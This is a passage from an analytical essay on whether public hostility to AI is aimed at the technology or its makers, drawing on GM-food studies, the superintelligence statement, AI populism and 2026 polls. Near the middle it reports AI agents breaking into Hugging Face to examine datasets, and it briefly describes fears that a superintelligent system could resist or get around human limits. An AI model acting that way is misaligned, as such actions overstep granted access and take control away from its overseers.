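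The researchers counted people as absolute opponents only if they agreed that genetic modification should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". To study the feelings behind that judgement, the researchers then described someone eating a modified food, knowingly in some versions and unknowingly in others. They concluded that disgust played a part.

A follow-up by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, Germany and France. The breakdown comes from their 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*.

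| Country | Do not oppose (%) | Would prohibit whatever the risks and benefits (%) | Other opponents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 53 | 12 |
| Germany | 17 | 73 | 10 |
| France | 9 | 85 | 6 |

In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) argued that the 2016 study's data contained no evidence of absolutism. In their analysis, perceived harm from modified food explained 30 times as much of the variation in people's moral judgements as disgust did, even among the supposed absolutists. Scott, Inbar and Rozin replied that both claims were false. The title of another 2016 response sums up the wider worry: *No, psychologists haven’t shown that GMO opponents don’t care about evidence*.

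Gray and Schein have a good point about how people read such a question. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer can't easily imagine a version with minor risks, and may choose the strongest answer to show how worried she is. If so, the "absolute" opponent is often a frightened person whom good evidence could persuade. The same doubt applies to the AI studies, which rely on similar questions. Even sincere absolutists may be open to persuasion, since Inbar and colleagues themselves found that these opponents could be moved, mainly by arguments that answered their moral concern.

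Neither side of this dispute asked whether people were objecting to Monsanto, the seed company that came to stand for modified crops. Golden Rice is the closest real example of a modified crop with a different kind of owner. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg, both at public universities, announced it in 2000. They had engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Poorer farmers could grow it without paying royalties, and a nonprofit institute in the Philippines developed varieties for local use.

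Opponents fought Golden Rice even though university scientists had invented it for a public-spirited purpose and the seed was free. In 2013 protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. The government approved the crop in 2021, but an appeal court revoked the permit in 2024 after Greenpeace, a Filipino farmers' group and others sued.

Resistance to Golden Rice may still have had something to do with companies. The agrochemical firm Syngenta held commercial rights to the rice and had granted the free licences, and some campaigners called it a Trojan horse that would open the market to company seed. People who distrust an industry may go on distrusting a product after the industry has stepped back. The campaigners were also organised groups with settled positions, and ordinary shoppers might have judged the rice more favourably.

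The comparison with AI has another limit. Most shoppers never chose modified food and saw no benefit from eating it, since a tomato that keeps longer mainly helps the shop. Many chatbot users, by contrast, sought the program out and find it useful. This may be why most participants in the AI studies didn't oppose it, whereas nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed modified food. If AI followed the same course, absolute opposition would probably centre on the uses where people see no benefit to themselves.

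### Danger in anyone's hands

The remaining ground concerns machines that would be more capable than people. On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the appeal, defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support for it.

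The objection is that a system that outthinks people at everything could resist or get around whatever limits they set, and nobody yet knows how to prevent that. Its owner's good intentions wouldn't help, because the owner would have lost control too. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement, as saying that people could neither understand nor control such a power. The commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* takes the statement to mean that nobody may do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. On that reading, it would bind a health ministry or a university just as it would OpenAI.

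The demand for public support, by contrast, concerns consent. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained in Hardin's account that the developers had never asked humanity for permission. This is a complaint about conduct, since a developer could ask. But both conditions must be met, so a popular, publicly owned project that nobody could control would still be unacceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that the proposal was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. If researchers found a reliable way to control such systems, he would presumably drop his objection, as the patient does when the program stops making mistakes.

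Not every signatory reasoned this way. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, also an actor, complained about products that groom children and make fortunes from advertising, which a different owner might not do. The signatories also ranged from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. People could sign the short text for different reasons, so it is hard to know which reason motivated most of the more than 71,000 signatures.

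It is hard to say how many ordinary people share the worry. Hardin reported a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the second figure that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because the 95% must include people who were unsure or who wanted some regulation but no halt. It is also much easier to agree with a cautious sentence that a pollster reads out than to raise the fear unprompted.

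Luccioni and LaCroix think this fear helps the industry, much as Krugman argues about forecasts of job losses. They think warnings that AI could end civilisation advertise the product's power and draw attention away from harms that are already happening. This may well explain why some executives talk as they do, though a warning that is good for business can still be correct. The argument is a poor explanation of why Yoshua Bengio, a university professor and one of the field's most cited scientists, signed a text asking the companies to stop.

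### Public ownership, consent and pay

The change-of-owner test gives a mixed result for artists. Some of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had experiences that came close to the test. One illustrator tried two image generators while they were still in development, and stopped on learning that the makers had taken art without the artists' permission. The illustrator might have kept using them if the artists had consented.

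Pay is harder to resolve. In the survey, 80% of artists believed they were competing with generative AI, and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. A licence fee compensates an artist for pictures she has already made but not for the commissions she won't get, and a generator trained with everybody's permission would compete with her just as much. A share of the generator's income could replace the money but, as with the session player, not the work.

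*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024) asked artists what they would consider fair in disclosure, ownership and payment. The answers are useful to lawmakers, but asking these questions assumes that fair terms exist. Jiang and colleagues would first ask whether artists want AI's help at all. Artists also have to believe the terms they are offered, even good ones. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey gave up Adobe's software entirely for fear that the company would train its AI on clients' work.

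The government already owns, or at least operates, military AI, and it remains unpopular. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 51% of Americans opposed the armed forces using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. On military surveillance, 45% were in favour and 44% against. Opinion seems to depend more on the task than on the owner, since the owner was the same in both questions. But many Americans distrust their government, so public ownership doesn't guarantee trust.

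Researchers can isolate the principled part of this opposition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The questions deliberately leave out accuracy, civilian deaths and the behaviour of enemies. Someone who agrees with all three statements probably cares little whether a company or an army built the weapon.

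Chad Whitacre, a programmer who had spent years trying to get open-source developers paid, announced in a May 2026 letter, quoted by Willison, that he was leaving the technology industry to live offline as a kind of "AI Amish". He had spent three twelve-hour days writing software with Anthropic's Claude and came away feeling that another person was sharing his inner monologue, and that this person was a computer system belonging to a large company. A different owner would remove the large company but not the feeling of a shared inner monologue. Whitacre is keeping his car and his electric light, which also come from large companies, because they don't make him into something he hates.

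## The case that the choice between them is a false one

Whitacre complained about the machine and its owner together. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the AI industry from San Francisco, thinks a growing political movement does the same. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), an essay on her site jasmi.news, she defined AI populism as a worldview that sees AI "as an elite political project to be resisted". AI populists believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it on an unwilling public so that they can lay people off and watch them. They don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or whether driverless taxis are a little safer, because they are rejecting the change in society that they expect AI to bring. They would find the change-of-owner test odd, because AI without the billionaires isn't what they oppose.

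Sun spent a week in Washington in February 2026 and described it in *my week with the AI populists*. People there brought up data centres most often, and blamed them for everything else they disliked, from junk on social media to the "transhuman freaks" who supposedly want to show porn to children. One person complained, in Sun's paraphrase, that all this mess was just to help kids cheat. That complaint covers the building, whoever built it and the effect of chatbots on homework, and the speaker probably never had a reason to separate them.

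Altman's home was attacked two months later. According to Sun, the 20-year-old accused of the attack had joined a PauseAI chat group and written about human extinction, which is a fear about the technology. He had also called AI executives "sociopaths/psychopaths" and told his readers that they were "almost nothing like you". Sun doesn't claim to know his motive, and one accused man is weak evidence about millions of worried people. Still, the man seems to have objected to both the technology and the people running the companies without feeling any tension between the two.

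The technology critic Brian Merchant doubts that people have formed a new worldview. He thinks they see AI as an extension of an already unequal system, so "AI populism" is just populism. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a post on the blog Precariat Musings, quotes him and adds a comparison with China, where young people also struggle to find work but the public is far more cheerful about AI. The blogger thinks this is because living standards in China have soared since 1979 and people trust their elites to share the gains, whereas many workers in English-speaking countries feel that life has been getting worse for just as long. The comparison keeps the technology roughly the same and changes the people in charge, but China also differs from the United States in its press, its politics and its recent memory of poverty, and any of these could affect what people tell a pollster.

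Sun's definition joins the complaint that billionaires run AI for their own ends with the complaint that AI brings a change people don't want. If billionaires lost control of AI, the first complaint would lapse, but the second might not. A cab driver who loses her living to a driverless taxi has lost it even if the city council owns the taxi.

The members of the movement differ in this way too. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Sun, listed trade unions that fear for their members' jobs, social conservatives who dislike AI companions, environmental campaigners who oppose data centres, and defenders of states' rights who don't want Washington to override state laws. A union might accept AI on terms it had negotiated, but a conservative who thinks a child shouldn't love a machine won't accept it on any terms. Sun calls the coalition formidable but fractured, and one conservative told her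 he was open to working with AI safety campaigners but wouldn't send his children to play at their homes. People with a common enemy can have different objections, and those differences matter as soon as someone has to draft a bill.

AI may not be the real target for some politicians either. Sun thinks that because nobody knows where AI is heading, politicians can use it to justify whatever they already wanted. Her examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, who has a new reason for public health insurance, and the Pentagon, which has a new reason to control private companies.

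### Machines that suit some owners better than others

AI populists believe that the technology and its owners are linked. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that such links often exist, rejecting the view that only the social system around a machine matters. In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor* (2020), he recalled that many social scientists had thought his question absurd because class struggle and elections seemed much more urgent than the properties of objects.

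Winner described two ways a machine can be political. In the first, people settle a dispute by choosing or designing a machine. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on moulding machines for his Chicago factory while fighting the union of skilled iron moulders. Unskilled workers could run the machines, which made worse castings at a higher cost. He abandoned them after three years, but by then he had destroyed the union. A cooperative of moulders would not have bought them, so the moulders' complaint about the machines was a complaint about McCormick.

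Winner's other main example is harder to classify. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a whole row of tomatoes in one pass, and bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner found nobody who accused the developers of a plot, and the farmworkers lost their jobs even though the university was public. Cheap loans or shared machines might have saved some of the small growers, but not the pickers' jobs.

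In the second way, which Winner thought more troubling, a technology requires or strongly favours a particular arrangement of power. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any government. He also quoted Friedrich Engels, who in 1872 applied something very like the change-of-owner test to a cotton mill. Engels asked anarchists to suppose that workers had overthrown the capitalists and owned the mill together. They would still have to keep the hours set by the steam engine and obey whoever coordinated the work. He concluded that a big factory's machinery was "much more despotic than the small capitalists who employ workers". Marx disagreed, at least in *Capital*, where he expected modern industry to make the old hierarchy obsolete.

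In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick puts AI in Winner's second group, as an inherently political technology that concentrates capital even when it works as intended. Amodei's point about scaling laws gives this view some support. But the claim that AI requires concentrated ownership is much stronger than the claim that it tends to produce it. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, so an AI model doesn't need a billionaire in the way that a bomb needs a commander. The most powerful models, which take enormous numbers of chips to train, may still nearly always belong to somebody rich or to a state.

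Winner called his own position "both/and". In his view, some technologies are flexible and others aren't, and a single system can have flexible parts and fixed ones. His essay therefore doesn't show that the owner and the machine are inseparable, though people often cite it for that. An objection to a flexible part is in effect an objection to conduct, since someone could have built the part differently, while an objection to a fixed part is an objection to the technology. On this view, the question of whether people object to the companies or the technology has no single answer for "AI" as a whole.

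Winner also noticed that the answer can change with time. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and they lose it as money, equipment and habit build up around their early choices. Suppose a town closes its benefits office and gives claimants a chatbot instead. It can change supplier in a year or two, but by then the experienced staff have gone and the building has another tenant. Residents who at first disliked the company's terms are left with a chatbot whichever company supplies it.

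### An inverted moral panic

Butterick treats AI as one thing with one tendency, but Luccioni and LaCroix deny that there is any such thing. They complain that people use the word loosely, that nobody has agreed what a system must do to qualify as AI, and that the systems given the label may have no common nature. A large language model and a small statistical program can both look for breast cancer in medical images, but they use very different amounts of energy. Luccioni and LaCroix accuse Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of profiting from this confusion. Huang told Klein in 2026 that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs that help climate scientists are mostly small, while large language models are responsible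 for the boom in data centres.

Luccioni and LaCroix base their explanation of the public's fear on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account of moral panics. In Cohen's sequence, the press exaggerates a small incident, and then politicians and other public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values. Experts offer warnings and remedies, and the authorities bring in punishments or laws that outlast the scare. Luccioni and LaCroix think the fear of AI follows this pattern, except that the industry itself is raising the alarm, so they call the panic inverted.

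| | Cohen's moral panic | The AI panic, according to Luccioni and LaCroix |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the alarm | Politicians and other public figures | Chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading AI companies |
| What people come to fear | A marginalised group | An imagined, hugely capable version of a commercial product |
| What they stop noticing | The failures of society behind their anxiety | Strained power grids, water use, lost jobs, copied work and surveillance |
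| What follows | Harsher policing and lasting stigma | More investment, and rules that large companies can best afford |

Warnings about the technology can serve the companies that make it. An executive warns that AI could destroy civilisation, and investors infer that the product must be very powerful. The same executive asks for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules to build it before China does. Journalists repeat the warning, and the public argues about whether a future machine might escape control. Disputes over electricity and wages then look like side issues, or like engineering problems that only the companies' own experts can solve. Governments respond with licences and other costly requirements, which may keep smaller competitors out. Because the machine now seems to act on its own, a company can blame it for the company's own failures.

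In this account, protesters who attack "AI" as a single menace unintentionally help the companies by confirming the industry's picture of it. A fair example of misdirected anger is the vandalism Luccioni and LaCroix describe at Mila, a research institute in Montréal, where vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls.

The argument about the word "AI" proves less than they want. They concede in a footnote that in public debate and on financial markets the term now largely means large language models and chatbots. That usage is still loose, but most people who say they hate AI aren't thinking of a tumour-detection program. Legislators also regulate weapons and vehicles without an exact account of what counts as either. They write a definition for the purpose and amend it when it fails.

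The panic is harder to establish. A moral panic by definition exceeds the real danger, so Luccioni and LaCroix would have to show how large the danger is. Instead, they show that executives had something to gain by exaggerating it. A drug company that sells a vaccine also gains from warnings about the disease, but doctors still have to count the patients to know how serious the disease is.

It is also doubtful that fear of AI kept benefiting the companies. As Ma reported, Amodei and Altman softened their forecasts about jobs while their companies prepared to sell shares, which would be odd if frightening people raised the share price. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the AI labs were "in full panic" about public dislike and losing control of policy, and that many people who build AI worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. The warnings may have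 begun partly as a sales pitch and then spread beyond their intended audience, which is Krugman's view and close to Sun's. That would fit the evidence better than the idea that the panic still benefits the people who started it.

Luccioni and LaCroix wrote in November 2026, but their doubts about usefulness rely on older evidence. They cite a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which programmers expected AI tools to speed up their work by 24% and instead took 19% longer. The trial, published in July 2025, tested tools from early that year. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is no guide to the present ones, and by February 2026 Sun was hearing engineers talk about letting Claude write all their code. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that coding assistants can make some work more efficient. Their argument is stronger when they add that a gain in programming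 doesn't prove a gain in every office, and that managers cut jobs because of gains they had only assumed.

The paper's own example of companies dodging blame also counts against its doubts about AI's capabilities. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI had developed went onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to examine datasets. Luccioni and LaCroix object that the discussion was about "rogue" agents instead of OpenAI's security. They are right that a company shouldn't escape liability because its software did something unexpected. But the agents did break in, so the threat is no longer only imagined, even though such software is a long way from the superintelligence in the warnings. A person could reasonably be angry with OpenAI over the incident and also think nobody should be running such agents yet.

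On the charge that protest feeds the hype, the same paper lists building pauses in New York, San Francisco and Thailand, strikes, and copyright lawsuits. The people behind these had quite specific targets, whatever was on their placards. Some of the real harms the paper lists also do not depend solely on who owns the technology. A public body that trained a model as large as OpenAI's would need about as much electricity.

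### Explanations that blame neither

Luccioni and LaCroix think executives manufactured much of the public's fear of AI. Some people in and around the industry also think the fear was manufactured, but they blame the industry's critics, its publicists, the press or China. On these accounts, the public has no real objection to the companies or the technology.

Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that in November 2025 Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules on advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The largest by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of Facebook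 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also pointed to polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

The donors and the money are real, but a map of grants can't show that the grants changed anyone's mind. Weiss-Blatt's billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, and some of Open Philanthropy's share paid for technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He supports the movement, but the surveys are mostly consistent with his claim, and a campaign about extinction ought to have produced more fear of extinction. Precariat Musings attributes the same gap with China to trust in elites, and the two polling figures don't show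 which explanation is right.

The timing slightly supports Sacks's argument. Pew's measure of concern jumped just as PauseAI was starting up and warnings about extinction first reached a wide audience, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time then.

The timing gives much less support to those who blame the media, because Pew's figure has barely moved since 2023 while horror stories about AI have multiplied. Lehane of OpenAI blamed negative coverage as well as the doomers, according to Entrepreneur, and Axios found the labs unsure how to advertise AI's benefits while social media and the mainstream press were full of horror stories. But some of those stories are about lawsuits by the families of dead teenagers, which a fair reporter could hardly have left out.

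Poor messaging is the explanation for the backlash that suits the industry best, because a company can fix its messaging without changing its product. According to iFeng, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a long essay in August 2026 that promised everyone a personal AI assistant for work, hobbies and raising children, and criticised other developers for dwelling on risk. Some of the industry's critics also blame its messaging. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* argues that executives' tone-deaf public messages, including talk of extermination, helped cause the backlash. But better messaging won't necessarily end the fears that those messages caused. An experiment by the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, found that different messages hardly changed people's views of AI's effects on society. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get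 Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily gave a simpler reason for the hostility, which is that disruption has winners and losers, and after watching technology for 20 years many Americans don't expect to be among the winners.

China is also suspected of stirring up the backlash. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had called opposition to data centres "not organic and local", and that the investor Gavin Baker suspected a campaign by the Chinese Communist Party. Neither offered much evidence, but there is some. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) described about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm that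 tried to turn Americans against AI.

Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, thinks the bot farms were too small and ineffective to explain much of the rise in opposition to data centres, though he has himself written well-known rebuttals of exaggerated claims about their water use. He cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 American voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them, and by May 2026 only 21% were in favour and 71% were against. A few hundred accounts could have given some residents an argument they hadn't heard before, but a resident who took up the argument about electricity prices from them would still be objecting to her electricity bill.

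## What surveys find about trust in AI and trust in AI companies

The usual summary of the surveys, as in Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026), is that people distrust AI and trust its makers even less. American polls from 2026 broadly agree. But low trust in the makers doesn't show that people would welcome the same AI from someone else.

### AI and its makers in the same survey

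At least four American polls in 2026 asked about both AI and AI companies. Gallup ran one with Bentley University in May. Morning Consult, a research company that tracks brands for paying clients, questioned 1,048 adults on 6 May, and *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents the results. Quinnipiac University published its second AI poll of the year on 30 September. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, questioned people from 1 to 5 October for *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026).

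| Poll of US adults | Views of AI | Views of the people and companies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | 39% say it does more harm than good, 9% more good than harm | 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly |
| Laughlin, May | 63% trust it a little or not at all | More people distrust AI companies than trust them to use it responsibly, by 14 points |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 53% expect more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, 24% have some or a lot |
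| Navigator Research, October | 46% favourable, 45% unfavourable | Mark Zuckerberg: 27% favourable, 53% unfavourable. Sam Altman: 13% and 22% |

The makers look worse than AI in most of these rows, but the two columns measure different things. A person can think a product does some good without trusting its seller. It is fairer to compare answers on similar scales. In Laughlin's survey, 37% trusted AI a lot or some, and in a February poll for the *Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. The matching figures are 27% for businesses that use AI and 24% for the leaders of AI companies. So people seem to trust the makers less, by about ten points, although the figures come from different pollsters and months.

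Opinions of AI and of its makers also rise and fall together. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%. In the previous two years, trust among all adults had risen slightly and fewer people thought AI harmful. The same events may have shaped both opinions, or many people may have a single opinion that they give in answer to either question.

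These polls show that some of AI's critics also use it, a question the usage figures left open. According to Navigator Research, 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI use it, and this group makes up about one American in six. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, reported that 48% of daily users were worried about AI.

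Frequent users of AI view it much more favorably than other people do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. Among frequent users, 29% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 29% a negative one. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one.

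In October 2026 the University of Southern California asked 2,980 people from a nationally representative panel about data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reported that even most daily AI users don't trust big technology companies to act in society's interest on this issue. That fits well with an objection to the companies' conduct, since these people have accepted the product.

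### What the wording does

NBC News and Navigator Research found almost identical negative shares, 46% in NBC's March poll and 45% in Navigator's October poll, but 26% were positive in the first and 46% in the second. The seven months between the polls may explain some of the difference, but the most likely reason is again that NBC offered a middle option. Only 9% of Navigator's respondents gave neither a positive nor a negative answer, so many people who would have chosen NBC's neutral answer probably said "favourable" instead.

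Most of the undecided must have leaned negative, however, when NBC asked the same voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs. According to The Washington Times (2026), 57% said the costs were greater and 34% said the benefits were. Someone may view AI favourably and still think its costs outweigh its benefits, so the two questions measure different parts of the same opinion.

Roser's finding that Americans are more negative than positive about AI, however the question is asked, therefore needs a small correction. Navigator's October result was a tie, and in January 2026 the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research found 44% optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. Neither result shows a majority in favour of AI. Navigator's tie may not last, because a month earlier the result was 42% positive and 51% negative. The net score among men aged 55 and over rose 22 points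 between the two polls, which looks more like noise in a small subsample than a real change in opinion.

Annenberg asked 1,241 people the same questions twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Most people therefore have a lasting but not very firm view.

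Wording matters just as much when the question is about companies. *National AI Toplines* (2025), published by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters. Asked whether they trusted or distrusted the technology companies developing AI to make safety enough of a priority, 70% chose distrust and 12% chose trust. Laughlin's respondents instead saw a list of statements about AI companies and marked the ones they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% marked neither. Many of the 74% who told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders may simply know nothing about them that would justify trust.

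The fear of extinction varies even more with the question format. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Laughlin's list, 20% agreed there was a real risk that the companies' products would end human civilisation. Warnings about rogue AI agents had spread between May and September, but they can hardly account for a gap of 53 points. People need less conviction to say they are "somewhat concerned" about a possibility than to agree that the risk is real.

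The complaints on Laughlin's list can still be compared with one another, because all 16 appeared in the same format. The most common were that people had used the products to spread misinformation (39%) and that the products threaten jobs (38%). Complaints about the companies' conduct followed closely, with 33% saying the companies dismiss legitimate concerns and 32% saying they train AI on people's data without clear consent. Only 23% agreed that the companies force their products on consumers, which put that complaint 14th. This counts against Heaven's view that resentment of the industry's relentless pushing is what really drives the backlash.

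### Which humans?

In September, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, programs that act on their own, doing the harm. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would do harm. These answers don't necessarily separate critics of the companies from critics of the technology.

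But "humans" is a wider group than "companies". It includes fraudsters who clone a grandchild's voice, hackers, foreign armies and police forces that watch their own citizens. Respondents may well have had such people in mind, since Navigator Research found that the greatest concern, shared by 75%, was bad actors using AI for things such as cyberattacks. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill summed up the results as a fear of harm "coming from AI and its users", and a model's users are rarely the people who made it.

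Fear of misuse would mostly survive a change of owner, so it is largely an objection to the technology. If a charity ran the most capable model, criminals would still want to use it, and if the charity published the model's files, they would have it. But part of the fear is about the owner's conduct, because an owner can refuse dangerous requests and a careless one may not bother.

The 33% are just as hard to classify. Some will think nobody can build an agent that is safe to release. Others may think a handful of companies are releasing agents before testing them properly, and would be satisfied with a slower, more cautious developer. Both of Quinnipiac's answers therefore include people with each objection, in unknown proportions.

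### Companies that few people can tell apart

Surveys can also separate the technology from its makers by asking about companies by name. Blue Rose Research did this on 19 and 20 December 2025 with 4,655 people from online panels, and published the figures in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) for the climate coalition America Is All In. The last column below comes from a separate survey of 2,187 registered voters, which the California Institute of Technology ran with YouGov in March 2026. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) describe that survey in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*

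| Company | Favourable (%) | Unfavourable (%) | Haven't heard enough (%) | Net favourability | Had heard of it, March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78 | 19 | 3 | +58 | 96 |
| Amazon | 76 | 21 | 3 | +56 | 96 |
| Anthropic | 8 | 13 | 79 | −5 | 47 |
| OpenAI | 29 | 36 | 35 | −7 | 74 |
| xAI | 11 | 33 | 56 | −22 | 15 |

Blue Rose concluded that Americans have nothing against technology companies in general but are concerned about AI companies. On this reading, the difference in attitudes comes from AI itself. People know Google for its search engine and maps, but OpenAI sells only AI, so anyone who dislikes AI has no other reason to like OpenAI.

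Unfamiliarity certainly holds down the AI companies' favourable scores, but they also do badly among people who have an opinion of them. Among respondents who had heard enough to have an opinion, 80% like Google, 45% like OpenAI, 38% like Anthropic and 25% like xAI. However, people who have an opinion of a little-known firm may have picked it up from a scandal.

Some of these opinions are based on little knowledge of the company. In December 44% of people rated xAI, but in March only 15% of voters said they had heard of it. The March respondents were answering carefully, since under 2% claimed to know a technology company that Alvarez and colleagues had made up. Many of the people who rated xAI in December must therefore have been guessing, perhaps from the letters "AI" in its name or a vague association with its owner, Elon Musk.

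Google's score is also evidence against the idea that people turn on companies for making AI. Google is one of the largest AI developers, and almost four in five Americans like it. The public seems able to approve of a company while disapproving of one of its products. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 61% of respondents thought smartphones had been good for society and 77% thought the same of computers, while 29% said AI's effect was positive and 43% negative. Largely the same companies sell all three, so if anger at those companies drove the hostility to AI, it ought to have hurt opinions of smartphones too.

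A trusted brand can help an AI product, though. Morning Consult asked people in March and April 2026 whether they trusted individual AI brands to do the right thing. Google's Gemini did best, with 38% trusting it and 15% not, and was the only brand whose score had risen steadily. For OpenAI, the figures were 32% and 23%, although Blue Rose had found that more people viewed it unfavourably than favourably. AI companies as a group had a net trust score of minus 14 on using AI responsibly. People appear to think worse of AI companies in general than of most individual ones.

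For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the political consulting firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone instead of ticking boxes, between 23 March and 3 April. In one question, the firm listed xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic and Google with some of their products, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most people had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart.

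Respondents who did have feelings about the companies talked about ethics, privacy and profit. Several praised Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. One 79-year-old woman told Slingshot Strategies that she would be more interested in using Claude as a result. She was judging the company's conduct, since she knew of nothing special about the program itself.

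The firm also asked what people thought of Musk owning xAI's chatbot, Grok. Their opinion of Grok depended more on what they already thought of Musk than on the product. This is the clearest sign in these surveys that an owner can determine how people see a chatbot, though the question began with Musk's name, which encourages people to answer that way.

Most AI companies don't have a leader as well known as Elon Musk. In Navigator's October poll, 65% didn't know enough about Sam Altman to rate him, and 83% didn't know Dario Amodei. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are famous and unpopular, with net ratings of minus 20 and minus 26. So when a pollster asks about "the leaders of AI companies", many people must be judging those two men or a general image of a billionaire.

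### Who else might run it

If people object to the companies, it matters whether they would prefer government. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reported a poll of 1,002 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran jointly for the broadcaster from 12 to 15 June 2026. Asked which was the greater threat to the country's future, 52% chose big tech and 47% big government. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% big tech.

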